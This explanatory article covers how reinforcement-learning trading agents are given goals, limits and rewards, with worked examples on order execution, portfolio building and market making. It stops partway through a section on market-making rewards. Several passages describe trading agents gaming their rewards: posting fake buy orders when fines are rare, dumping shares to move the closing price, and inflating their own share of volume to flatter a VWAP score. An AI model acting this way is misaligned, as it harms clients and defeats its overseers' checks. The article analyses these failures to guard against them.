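# Specifying objectives and constraints for reinforcement-learning trading agents

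## What a trading mandate is and how a reinforcement-learning agent trades

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program that observes a financial market and learns by trial and error how to place orders in it. Its designers write a reward, a number the agent receives after each step, rather than trading rules. A training procedure then searches for the behaviour that produces the largest total reward. Banks and researchers have applied the method to selling large blocks of shares, hedging derivatives, building portfolios and quoting prices to other traders.

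Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018), in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, describe the hand-written algorithms that their team at J.P. Morgan inherited. These ran to tens of thousands of lines of code, with a new layer of logic for each special case. Training an agent is attractive because it replaces much of this code. The hard part is then to decide what counts as doing well and express it as a reward and a set of constraints, instead of deciding what the program does in each situation. Anything the firm wants but leaves out of the reward and constraints does not affect what the agent learns.

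### The four parts of a mandate

A mandate is what a firm or its client wants from trading. It has four parts:

- **Goal:** the result the trading should produce.
- **Risk appetite:** how much uncertainty about that result the client or firm will accept for a better result on average.
- **Limits:** the lines that the client or firm draws around size, speed, price or holdings.
- **Legal duties:** what statutes, regulators and exchanges demand, whatever it does to the result.

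What fills these four headings depends a great deal on who is trading.

| | Goal | Risk appetite | Limits | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency broker** (carries out clients' orders) | A good price for the client's order | The client's, often given as a level of urgency | Order size, deadline, worst acceptable price | Best execution for the client; no disruption of the market |
| **Asset manager** (invests other people's money) | Return over months or years, often against an index | The level promised to investors | Caps on single holdings, sectors and countries | Loyalty to investors; the fund's published terms |
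| **Market maker** (quotes prices to buy and to sell, all day) | The gap between the two prices | How many unsold shares the firm will hold | Caps on inventory and losses | Quoting obligations on some exchanges; no manipulation |
| **Proprietary desk** (trades the firm's own money) | Profit | What the firm's capital can bear | Caps on positions, losses and borrowing | No client to serve, but the same ban on manipulation |

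The broker has the most parties to satisfy. Bacoyannis and colleagues list client instructions to keep the amount sold roughly equal to the amount bought, hold exposure to a given country or industry within bounds, and limit the effect on the market price. European law also requires "best execution", the best possible result for the client, and in some regions the operator must be able to explain how the algorithm's actions produced that result.

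The proprietary desk looks like the easy case, since its goal is already a number. Its legal duties are not.

### Orders and the order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled orders ranked by price and, at each price, by time of arrival. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller asks is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A passive order waits in a queue in the book, where it may get a better price but may never trade. An aggressive order trades immediately against orders already in the book, but at a worse price than a passive order might get.

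Suppose the ask is €50.01, and buyers are waiting for 800 shares at €49.99, 1,200 at €49.98 and 1,500 at €49.97. An aggressive order to sell 3,000 shares uses up the first two queues and takes 1,000 shares from the third. The seller receives a little under €49.98 per share on average, and the bid drops by two cents. Traders call the price change caused by one's own orders market impact. Some of it is mechanical, as in this example, and the rest comes from other traders who see the sale, guess that more is on the way and lower their prices.

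Traders therefore split a large order into pieces and send those to the exchange. The full instruction is called the parent order, and the pieces are called child orders.

### A client sells 100,000 shares

This running example uses one parent order with invented figures. A pension fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares by the close, six hours away. The shares trade at about €50, so the order is worth about €5 million. On a normal day, about 2 million of the company's shares change hands.

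If the broker sold all 100,000 shares immediately, the last of them would go for very little, because the order is nearly thirty times the number of shares waiting at the three best prices in the book above. Selling slowly enough that nobody notices exposes the fund to changes in the market price instead. If the price typically moves €1 up or down before the close, holding the whole position until then exposes the fund to a swing of about €100,000. Selling at a steady pace cuts the typical swing to about €58,000, provided that successive price moves are independent. Bacoyannis and colleagues draw a general lesson from the same two extremes: "there are no solutions, only trade-offs". The right speed for this client lies somewhere between them and depends on how the client weighs market impact against risk.

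Part of what the fund wants is in its instruction to the broker: sell all 100,000 shares, finish by the close, and get a good price. The fund may also specify an urgency level or a price below which the broker must not sell.

The rest it would not think to say:

- Do not reveal the order. If others learn that a large seller is at work, they will sell first.
- Do not disturb the market. The fund probably holds other shares in the same company and will be back tomorrow with another order.
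- Do not break the law, for instance by posting fake buy orders to prop up the price while selling.
- Do not sell 120,000 shares and try to buy 20,000 back more cheaply. The fund asked for a sale and has no interest in a bet.

A human trader needs none of this spelled out. For an agent, someone has to turn every item into a number or a block.

### How reinforcement learning works

Rubtsov (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a briefing for financial institutions, explains the method with a game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of eight, and whoever has to take the last match pays the other a dollar. The program starts with the rules but no strategy, and plays 25,000 games against an opponent that moves at random. For each pile size, it records the average payoff that followed each move. It usually repeats the move with the best average, but occasionally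 tries another to see whether it does better. By the end, taking three matches from the pile of eight has an average payoff of one dollar. That move leaves the opponent with five matches, and the program can then always force the opponent to take the last one. The program learned this strategy from the payoffs. As Rubtsov stresses, the designer uses the payoff to specify the goal, and the program has to find out how to reach it.

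In reinforcement learning's standard vocabulary, the number of matches left in the game is the *state*, the number taken is the *action*, and the dollar won or lost is the *reward*. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*. Trying moves with a poorer record is *exploration*.

For the broker's agent, the state is what the agent observes: shares left to sell, time left, the order book and its own orders waiting in it. An action is a bundle of child orders to send or cancel. As a first attempt at a reward, let it be the euros received for the shares sold in each step. (Practitioners usually measure against a benchmark price, a reference price for judging the trade.) If the agent acts T times before the close, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

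J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T ]

Here E is the average over the random events that can occur while the agent follows π, such as price moves and other traders' orders. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. With γ at 0.99, a euro that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 cents. An order that ends at the close needs no discounting, and Bacoyannis and colleagues omit the factor in this case. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives the average proceeds of the sale.

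The *value function* gives the same expected sum from a given state onward. For example, it estimates how much more a policy will bring in with 40,000 shares unsold and one hour to go. The agent needs this estimate because the quality of a single trade shows only later, and a sale that looks poor at noon can turn out to be the best of the day. The agent also has many trades to judge. If it reconsiders its orders every second, it makes 21,600 decisions in six hours, compared with about 40 moves in a game of chess and 200 in Go, by Bacoyannis and colleagues' count. In their system, some policies learn narrow skills over short periods, such as how to place a passive order, and another policy learns over a longer period when to use each skill.

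Training changes the policy by small corrections. In a common family of methods, called actor-critic, the policy is a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. A large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determines how the probabilities depend on the state. At first the parameters are arbitrary and the agent trades badly. After each action in an order, the training program compares what followed with what the value function had predicted. If the result was better than predicted, the program adjusts the parameters to make that action more probable in similar states; if it was worse, the program makes the action less probable. It also corrects the value function. Over very many orders, the policy moves towards whatever raises the total reward. Unless the designers also build constraints into the training, only the reward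 steers these corrections, so a client's wish that doesn't affect the reward has no effect on the policy.

An agent that explores with real orders makes its mistakes with a client's money, so firms train agents on historical data or in a simulator, an artificial market that runs on a computer. Historical data show the prices that occurred, but not those that would have occurred had the agent sold another 5,000 shares. A simulator can include the market's reaction to the agent's orders, but only as well as its builders understand it, and Bacoyannis and colleagues concede that theirs reproduces some properties of real markets and misses others. A CFA Institute summary of a 2025 practitioners' chapter by Igor Halperin, Petter Kolm and Gordon Ritter recommends that firms train the agent on historical data, test it in a simulator that includes market impact and delays, and then run it alongside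 the existing process before letting it trade for real, with caps and a kill-switch.

An agent rewarded for euros received can learn some of what the pension fund left unsaid. If it reveals the order, other traders push the price down and its later sales bring in less. It can learn to avoid this, but only if the simulated traders react as real ones would. Disturbing the market lowers its reward only while it still has shares to sell, so a price slump after the last sale makes no difference to it. A fake buy order that lifts the price *raises* the reward, and the simulator does not include prosecution for it. Bacoyannis and colleagues use two terms from criminal law to separate what an agent can learn from what it must be told. An agent can learn by itself that an act is *malum in se*, bad because of the losses it brings, but it cannot learn from its environment and history that an act is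 *malum prohibitum*, bad because someone has forbidden it. The firm has to supply the prohibition.

### Where firms use these agents

Order execution, the task in the example, was an early market use of reinforcement learning. J.P. Morgan's team was already running the second generation of its order-placement engine in 2018, and Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, an execution platform based on reinforcement learning, in October 2020. Rubtsov also names the pension manager OPTrust, which used reinforcement learning to manage portfolio risk. The CFA Institute summary still lists execution among the best first uses, together with portfolio rebalancing and option hedging, because feedback comes quickly and results can be compared with those of established methods.

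It is harder to say how many firms run such agents today, because recent surveys count AI agents of every kind. Many of these are built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and have little in common with an agent that learned to trade from a reward. The two groups do overlap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, treats reinforcement learning as one of several ways to adapt them. The survey found 80 systems that issue trades and have been through a backtest, a simulation or live trading. Only 47 of them included explicit trading costs, which suggests that a good part of this research is not yet ready for use on a dealing desk.

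The British figures are the most detailed, though the same caution applies. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the survey in full, and 80% of them had deployed AI agents. In 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. In Hong Kong, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that a regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used AI agents, in some cases for trading-related work.

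At many large firms, people still decide *what* to trade. S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* describes investment teams that use AI to summarise research but make the decisions themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This is probably consistent with JPMorgan's use of an order-placement engine, since in a case like the pension fund's order, a person has already decided to sell and the agent only works out how. Surveys that ask about "executing trades" may miss this distinction, so the 9% could understate how much learned execution is in use.

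Bond markets are further behind. Gestión's *La IA avanza en el mercado de bonos* reports that early adopters use AI agents mainly to gather and analyse information before a trade, although one product, Agentic BondGPT, can already create orders and start trades on a human trader's behalf. A senior HSBC executive told the newspaper that agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within a couple of years, with experienced traders supervising them. The traders in St. Clair's (2026) *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect a longer wait, partly because of the risk of an agent going rogue.

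## What changes when one agent both models the market and decides

In a conventional trading system, one part forecasts the market and another decides how to act on the forecast. A reinforcement-learning agent goes directly from observations to orders, which changes where a firm can specify its objectives and constraints.

### Three ways to build a trading system

Bacoyannis and colleagues describe three "cultures" in quantitative finance and associate each with a generation of researchers.

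The oldest approach is data modelling. Its followers believe that a fairly simple mechanism generates market prices, so they write a formula for it, estimate the parameters from data and pass the result to a separate decision procedure. For the pension fund's sale, the formula might put the price impact at one cent for every 10,000 shares sold in an hour. Anyone on the desk can understand that formula and challenge it. But markets need not be simple, and Bacoyannis and colleagues warn that simple models often give a false sense of certainty.

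Machine learning drops the assumption of simplicity. Researchers fit large, sometimes opaque functions to the data without claiming that they reveal how the market works, an approach Bacoyannis and colleagues call "more Darwinian than Newtonian". The output still goes to a separate decision procedure. A trader can no longer follow how the system arrived at its forecast, but can still see the forecast, such as a fall of three cents in the next ten minutes.

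In algorithmic decision-making, the newest approach, researchers train an agent directly to tell good decisions from bad ones, without a separate step for learning how the world works. The agent produces no market forecast, although its value function predicts the agent's future reward.

### Where a person can step in

Consider how a conventional system would handle the order to sell 100,000 shares by the close.

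The system begins with forecasts of how many shares will trade each hour, how far the price may swing and how much each sale will push it down. Staff can check every forecast against what happened and overrule any of them. If the company whose shares are being sold publishes its results at three o'clock, a trader can raise the forecast of afternoon price swings, and the system will sell more before then.

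The forecasts go to an optimiser, a program that searches for the selling schedule with the best score under a formula. The formula might add the expected cost of market impact to a risk penalty multiplied by λ (lambda), a number that represents the client's risk aversion. The firm specifies the goal and the risk appetite in this formula. It can also give the optimiser limits, such as requiring the sales to total exactly 100,000 shares.

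Hand-written rules then check each order before it reaches the exchange. A rule against buying while the client's instruction is to sell will stop a fake buy order, regardless of the forecasts or the order's score. Finally, the trader watches the sale and can slow it down or stop it.

In the merged agent, a single neural network replaces the forecasts, the optimiser and many of the rules. The firm can still shape the reward, the constraints and the training environment, and put controls around the finished agent. The table shows which of these the firm would use for some common requirements.

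| What the broker wants | Conventional system | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sell faster, because the client has become nervous | Raise λ | Change the reward and retrain, unless the agent trained with urgency as an input |
| Prepare for a turbulent afternoon | Edit the forecast | Include such afternoons in training and show the agent the announcement calendar |
| Sell exactly 100,000 shares | Constraint in the optimiser | Constraint on the agent's actions |
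| Never post a buy order | Rule before the exchange | The same rule, or no buy orders among the available actions |
| Stop now | Trader's override | Kill switch |

The last two rows hardly change. A flat prohibition is about as easy to enforce on a merged agent as on any other system, provided that somebody thinks of it and can write a test for it. Matters of degree are harder, because the firm has to settle them before training. Diagnosis is also harder. If a conventional system sells badly, staff can find out whether the forecast was wrong or the optimiser made poor use of a good one. With a merged agent, they can't easily tell which happened, because they have only the overall result and the network's parameters to examine.

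Few real systems fully merge market modelling and decision-making. The J.P. Morgan team can impose reasonable rules of its own on the policy that chooses between the agent's skills. Bacoyannis and colleagues favour dividing the agent into layers partly because it helps them understand what the agent does and why.

### What an agent can find out for itself

Criminal law distinguishes acts that are bad for their consequences (*malum in se*) from acts that are bad because they are forbidden (*malum prohibitum*). Criminal lawyers place fraud in the first group because it is wrong in itself. In training, however, a bad consequence counts only if it lowers the reward, so an agent rewarded for its own proceeds cannot learn from training that fraud is wrong if the fraud is profitable.

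So whether the agent learns a rule in training depends on the reward and the training environment as well as on the act, sometimes unexpectedly. Suppose an exchange accepts only prices in whole cents. The rule is pure convention, and an order at €49.985 would do no harm. The agent will still learn the rule quickly, because the simulator rejects such orders and the shares stay unsold.

By contrast, holding too large a position before a crash is bad because of its consequences, but an agent can learn this only if its training data contain a crash. In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) recalls the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998. Its risk calculations had left out earlier periods of high volatility such as 1987.

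A rare fine is the hardest case. Suppose a fake buy order earns the agent €500 on average, and the regulator catches one in 100,000 and fines the firm €10 million. If the agent posts 20,000 fake orders during training, there is an 82% chance that no fine occurs and the agent learns that fake orders are worth €500 each.

More training does not solve this. After ten million fake orders the agent would have met about a hundred fines, which average out at €100 per order, and would correctly estimate that each fake order still earns €400 on average. A fine of €100 million would make the practice unprofitable, but only at that rate of detection. If the agent came across market conditions in which the regulator rarely looks, it would start placing fake orders again. It has learned only how much the offence costs on average, but the firm must not commit the offence even when it is profitable. Hall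 asks for tests of whether a trading model values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught".

The agent's task would be harder in practice than in this example. A regulator may take years to impose a fine, but the rewards for the pension fund's order stop at the close, so they would not reflect it. Historical data come mostly from traders who obeyed the ban, so they contain few fake orders and even fewer penalties. A firm could add invented penalties to its simulator, but the firm would then be specifying the ban itself instead of having the agent learn it from data.

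### The argument step by step

The case for worrying about merged agents runs as follows:

1. Training moves a policy towards whatever earns more reward, within the constraints and the environment that the designers provide.
2. A merged agent has no separate forecast, scoring formula or rule through which a person could add anything else.
3. Some parts of the mandate make no difference to the reward in training.
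4. Training therefore gives the policy no reason to respect those parts, and pushes against them wherever breaking them pays.
5. The firm has to write them into the reward, the constraints or the environment, or enforce them from outside.

Claim (1), about training, is nearly true by definition. Training can fall short of the best policy, so an agent might never find a profitable offence, but no compliance officer would want to rely on that. The fine supports claim (3), about gaps in the reward. Claim (2), that people have no other way to influence the system, is the weakest. It holds only to the extent that modelling and deciding are merged, and J.P. Morgan's system has a layer where people can impose rules.

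If these claims hold, the conclusion follows, but they do not establish that firms should keep the stages apart. That would also require the separate stages of a conventional system to serve the intentions people state in them, and a growing literature disputes that they do.

### Forecasters have objectives too

A forecaster also learns from a number, usually the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome averaged over many cases. Reducing this error is not the goal of trading.

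Suppose one share will return 1% and another 2%, and an optimiser puts all the money into the share with the higher forecast. Forecaster A predicts 1.6% for the first share and 1.5% for the second. Forecaster B predicts 0% and 5%. A's squared errors add up to 0.61 and B's to 10, so A is much more accurate. But A ranks the shares in the wrong order, so the optimiser earns 1% with A's forecasts and 2% with B's.

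Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, makes the same point with a choice between two roads, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The line that fits the cost data far better gives the wrong threshold for switching roads, while a line with a poor fit gives the right one. Liu measures a forecast by its *decision loss*, which is how much worse the resulting decision turns out than the best decision with hindsight. Forecaster A has a decision loss of one percentage point, and forecaster B has none.

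Decision-focused learning trains forecasters on decision loss instead of forecast error. Ordinary training implicitly assumes that better forecasts make better decisions. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) says this assumption often fails in practice. Two-stage systems are still widely used, according to *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (2026), although small forecast errors can substantially change a portfolio's holdings.

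Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, work out what the switch does to a forecaster. Their optimiser chooses the portfolio weights w that maximise

wᵀμ̂ − λwᵀΣw

where μ̂ is the list of forecast returns, Σ is the covariance matrix (a table of how much the shares move, singly and together) and λ is risk aversion as before. Without further constraints, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ̂/2λ. Lee and colleagues score those weights with the true returns μ and ask how the score changes as the forecast changes. Training then pushes the forecast in the direction

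(1/2λ) Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂)

whereas training on squared error pushes it in the direction (μ − μ̂). The difference is the factor Σ⁻¹, which weights errors by how the shares move together. Take two shares with equal volatility and a correlation of 0.9. Overestimating one and underestimating the other by the same amount produces a push 19 times as strong as overestimating both. This makes sense, because the optimiser would respond to the first mistake with a large bet on one near-twin against the other.

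Ordinary training and decision-focused training both stop adjusting the model when its forecast is perfect, so they differ only in which errors they tolerate. According to Liu's survey of the theory, ordinary training needs less data when the forecasting model can represent the true relationship, but decision-focused training can do better when it can't. Few people would claim to have the true model of the stock market.

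Lee and colleagues then compared forecasters trained on squared error, on decision loss and on mixtures of the two, at four levels of risk aversion. They used data from 2010 to 2024 on the shares in the Dow Jones 30 and S&P 100 indices. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return, usually after subtracting the return on a safe asset, by its volatility. Pure decision loss beat pure squared error in seven of the eight comparisons. A mixture had the best ratio in six, so their claim that mixtures "consistently" win is a little strong.

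More troublingly, when the forecaster was trained purely on decision loss and single holdings were uncapped, the optimiser put all the money into one share at every level of risk aversion, λ. With squared error, the average number of holdings rose from 1.4 to 4 as λ increased. On the S&P 100, raising λ from its lowest to its highest level did not reduce the largest fall from a peak under decision loss, which went from 24.9% to 27.6%. With squared error, it shrank from 26.6% to 19.4%.

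The formula still contained λ, but a client who asked for caution would not have got a cautious portfolio, because the forecaster had learned to overestimate the returns of the shares it favoured and underestimate the rest. Lee and colleagues call these biases "features, not flaws" and trace them to the factor Σ⁻¹. Their loss function probably contributes too, since it scores each portfolio on the next day's actual returns, and in hindsight the best portfolio for a single day is often just the share that rose most.

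Accurate forecasts can also serve more than one mandate. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) reports that in a portfolio test where the constraints changed after training, ordinary squared-error training had the lowest decision loss of all the methods compared. That matters to an asset manager whose clients each have their own limits and sometimes revise them.

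The objection is therefore partly right. Separated systems contain an objective that nobody chose for its own sake. But squared error is at least easy to understand and check, and people can still decide what the later stages should do. When the forecaster trains on the final decision, its outputs are no longer forecasts in the ordinary sense and may mislead a trader who reads or edits them.

### AlphaPortfolio and the case for direct optimisation

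Cong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *AlphaPortfolio*, use reinforcement learning to build share portfolios directly, without forecasting returns first. An earlier draft by Cong, Tang and colleagues (2021) gives the reasoning in detail. Return forecasts contain large errors, and an optimiser tends to magnify them. Much of the forecasting effort is also wasted, because a fund that only buys shares gains nothing from knowing exactly how badly a poor share will do. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the portfolios it tries, whereas training a network on examples of ideal portfolios would require knowing what the ideal portfolio for a given month was, which nobody does.

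Using one agent for both tasks also widens the choice of objectives. The Sharpe ratio for a whole year is not the sum of twelve monthly scores, so a system that optimises month by month cannot optimise it directly. AlphaPortfolio can, because it receives its reward at the end of the year.

Cong and colleagues' network uses 51 characteristics of each company over the previous twelve months to compare companies and score their shares. It buys the tenth of shares with the highest scores and bets against the tenth with the lowest. They trained it on American shares from 1965 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2016, updating it every year. It had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0. A two-step method, which used a similar network to forecast returns and then sorted shares by forecast, had a ratio of 0.36 with holdings weighted by company size.

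Most of that gap has little to do with merging. The rival lacked the component that compares companies, and it weighted its holdings by size, which also hurts AlphaPortfolio, cutting its ratio to below 1.5. Without the comparison component, and against a rival with equal holdings, the direct method leads by 1.55 to 0.94. If both leave out the smallest fifth of companies by New York Stock Exchange size, the lead is 2.03 to 1.85. The rival also only ranks shares by expected return and has no optimiser to account for risk. A good conventional system would have one, so this comparison does not show how AlphaPortfolio would fare against such a system.

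Cong and colleagues also retrained the system with two other rewards. The first was the year's cumulative return, with the fund closing if it lost half its value. The second was a fund manager's pay over four years, made up of a small fee on assets plus a tenth of any gains.

| Reward in training | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
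| Sharpe ratio over a year | 17.0% | 8.5% | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| Cumulative return, with closure after a 50% loss | 26.6% | 15.4% | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| Manager's pay | 42.9% | 23.9% | 1.79 | 1.23 |

When the reward was the Sharpe ratio, the system avoided small, hard-to-trade shares without being instructed to, because such shares are volatile and volatility lowers the ratio. When the reward was the manager's pay, it seems to have favoured them. If an investor dislikes hard-to-trade shares but doesn't say so, whether the system avoids them can depend on which reward is used.

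These results support both sides, because they show that direct optimisation can pursue goals that a forecaster cannot express, but also that it pursues the stated goal even when the consequences are unwanted. *Objective Driven Portfolio Construction Using Reinforcement Learning*, which extends AlphaPortfolio to rewards that account for drawdowns and turnover, assumes that one strategy cannot serve investors with different objectives. A firm with fifty mandates may therefore have to train and check fifty policies, or one policy that takes the mandate as an input.

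The evidence is also limited for order execution, because AlphaPortfolio's trades do not move prices in the main tests. The pension fund's broker has to account for how its own trades move prices.

### Learned signals, conventional trading

Hall suggests a compromise in which firms use deep learning to look for trading signals, then build those signals into more traditional and predictable algorithms. He understood in 2024 that some firms already worked this way. Others had not gone that far. He cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found that proprietary traders used machine learning widely but relied mainly on linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks.

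The compromise brings back the optimiser, the rules and the trader's ability to edit a forecast. It also removes the incentive in the rare-fine example, because a program that only forecasts prices places no orders and so cannot learn that fake ones are profitable. Someone would have to write the offence into the trading code, where a colleague could find it.

When one agent both models the market and decides, there is less protection against bad signals. Hall gives the example of researchers who changed a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, which made an image-recognition network label it a gibbon with high confidence. He worries that a tiny change in market prices could likewise turn "buy" into "strong sell". Conventional code would also act on that signal, but only up to its limits on order size and losses. Hall wants every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits,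 human oversight and a kill switch. He holds managers responsible for any harm that results from choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

A firm that takes this route also has to train its forecaster for accuracy rather than trading profit, and accept some loss of performance. Training the signals on profit, the obvious way to improve them, is decision-focused learning, and the λ in the firm's optimiser may then lose its effect, as it did in Lee and colleagues' tests. None of these studies measures the performance loss against a strong conventional system.

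Separating forecasting from decision-making probably loses less when choosing a portfolio than when executing an order. A portfolio optimiser needs a manageable list of forecasts, whereas an execution system would need to forecast how the market will react to each bundle of orders it might send, every second for hours. A merged agent is therefore a more natural fit for execution. The agent's own orders can also move prices during execution, so a missing prohibition is most likely to matter there.

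## Choosing the quantity to reward

The number of euros received is a crude reward for the pension fund's agent, because it depends mostly on the share price when the order arrived. Traders instead compare the sale with a benchmark price, and the choice of benchmark and risk term can change which policy is best. Market makers and portfolio managers also have to choose among several measures of profit.

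### Arrival price

Implementation shortfall is the gap between the price when the order arrived and the average price the trader obtained. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses the midpoint between the bid and ask when the order starts as the arrival price. If that midpoint was €50.00 and the fund's 100,000 shares sell for €49.94 on average, the shortfall is 6 cents a share, or €6,000.

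This benchmark suits a manager whose reason for trading will soon be out of date. According to *Leveraging IS and TC* (2024), managers often use it when they pursue short-term gains. For example, a manager who decided to sell at €50 wants to know what it cost to carry out that decision.

The arrival price is known from the start, so the agent can receive an immediate reward for each sale, equal to the number of shares sold times the difference between the sale price and €50. Over the whole order, these rewards add up to the proceeds minus €5 million. Subtracting a fixed sum cannot change which policy is best, but it removes the effect of variation in the starting price, which makes different orders easier to compare in training.

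An agent rewarded only for reducing average shortfall has no reason to trade quickly. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall, trading slowly costs nothing on average and reduces market impact. The reward must also penalize risk to give the agent a reason to trade sooner.

Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss built the standard model of this trade-off. As *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) explains, their trader chooses the schedule that minimises

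E + λV

where E is the expected shortfall, V is its variance and λ is risk aversion. The price moves at random. Each sale also pushes it down permanently, in proportion to the sale's size, and temporarily lowers the price received for that sale. When trading is continuous, the permanent effect costs the same under every schedule that only sells, so the trader only has to minimise

∫ (a·v² + λσ²x²) dt

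where x is the number of unsold shares, v is the speed of selling, a is the strength of the temporary impact and σ² is the variance of price moves per hour. The first term grows with haste and the second with waiting. The best schedule is

x(t) = X·sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT), with k = √(λσ²/a)

For the pension fund, X is 100,000 shares and T is six hours. The function sinh u is (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2.

The product kT measures how urgently the agent sells. When kT is close to 0, the agent sells at a steady pace, and half the order remains after three hours. When kT is 2, the agent sells 29,600 shares in the first hour and 9,400 in the last, so about 32% remains after three hours. Compared with the steady pace, this faster start reduces the typical swing in the fund's proceeds from €58,000 to €47,000 and raises the cost of temporary impact by about 19%. A firm can derive λ from a utility function, a formula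 for how much the client values each possible outcome.

### VWAP and the closing price

The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, is the average price of all trades in a period, with larger trades counting for more. *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (2015) calls it the most common benchmark. An agent can stay close to VWAP by selling in proportion to the market's volume. Bacoyannis and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for this when it should blend in with the market, because they expect an agent that stands out to reveal its intentions. This reward therefore serves one of the fund's unstated goals.

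The closing price matters most to index funds, which use it to limit tracking error, the amount by which a fund's return strays from its index. When the closing price is the benchmark, the risk comes from selling early, because the close may turn out higher. If the risk term counts shares already sold instead of shares unsold, the best schedule is the arrival-price schedule in reverse.

The table shows how many of the 100,000 shares would remain unsold under each reward. The VWAP column assumes that 15%, 12%, 11%, 13%, 19% and 30% of the market's volume trades in the six successive hours.

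| Hours elapsed | Arrival price, kT near 0 | Arrival price, kT = 2 | VWAP | Closing price, kT = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,300 | 70,400 | 85,000 | 90,600 |
| 2 | 66,700 | 48,700 | 73,000 | 80,200 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 32,400 | 62,000 | 67,600 |
| 4 | 33,300 | 19,800 | 49,000 | 51,300 |
| 5 | 16,700 | 9,400 | 30,000 | 29,600 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark also affects who bears the risk of a falling market. *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* describes an arrangement in which the broker pays the client the benchmark price for every share and takes any gain or loss on the sale. The client takes no risk if the benchmark is the arrival price, but takes most of it if the benchmark is VWAP. If the shares slid steadily from €50 to €45, the agent in the VWAP column would sell at about €47.10, match its benchmark and score zero, even though the fund would receive about €290,000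 less than at the arrival price.

The closing price has a worse problem, because the agent's last sales can move it. Suppose the agent has sold 60,000 shares at €49.95 and dumps the remaining 40,000 just before the close. This pushes the closing price down to €49.75, and those shares sell for €49.85 on average. Measured against the closing price, the agent has gained 20 cents a share on the first batch and 10 cents on the second, or €16,000 in total, but the fund has received €4,000 less than if all the shares had sold at €49.95. *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* warns that a broker may try to profit in this way.

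Using VWAP as the benchmark can also lead to trades the fund never asked for. *Optimal VWAP execution under transient price impact* (2019) analyses a market in which each trade's price impact fades over time. The best schedule against VWAP includes purchases as well as sales, even when the best schedule against the arrival price does not. An agent that found this schedule would buy shares for a client who wants to sell, unless the firm blocked buy orders.

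### How a VWAP score can conceal a poor price

A VWAP over all trades includes the agent's own. Suppose the agent accounts for a fraction f of the volume and sells at an average price A, while everyone else trades at an average price B. The VWAP is then fA + (1 − f)B, and the agent's slippage, its shortfall against the benchmark, is

VWAP − A = (1 − f)(B − A)

If the agent is 5% of the volume and sells 4 cents below everyone else, its measured slippage is 3.8 cents. Now suppose it sells all 100,000 shares in a short period in which others trade another 100,000, making it 50% of the volume, and the desk calculates VWAP over that period. Selling so quickly puts its price 7 cents below everyone else's, but its measured slippage is only 3.5 cents. The true gap has widened by €3,000 over the whole order, yet the score has improved. If the agent were the seller in every trade, it would match VWAP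 at any price.

The agent can exploit this only if it can influence f. If the desk always measures VWAP from the order's arrival until the close, the size of the order largely determines f, and the main effect is to make large orders look better than they should compared with small ones. If the measurement stops when the agent finishes, the agent can raise f by trading faster.

Leaving the agent's own trades out of the average removes the factor (1 − f), but the agent still affects the prices others receive. If its sales push the whole market down, the benchmark falls too. One safeguard is to use more than one benchmark. For example, *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* measures slippage against both VWAP and the arrival price.

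### Market making and the cost of inventory

A market maker has no parent order to complete, so profit seems the obvious reward. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, divide that profit into two parts:

profit = income from the spread + inventory × change in the midpoint

Buying 1,000 shares one cent below the midpoint brings in €10 of spread income. A market maker that already holds 10,000 shares, the most that Spooner and Savani allow, gains or loses €100 whenever the midpoint moves by a cent. These inventory gains and losses can easily outweigh the spread income, so an agent trained on raw profit may learn to bet on prices instead of earning the spread.

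Spooner and Savani tried two alternatives. Symmetric damping removes a fraction δ of both gains and losses on inventory. Asymmetric damping removes that fraction of the gains only:

reward = profit − max(0, δ × inventory × change in the midpoint)

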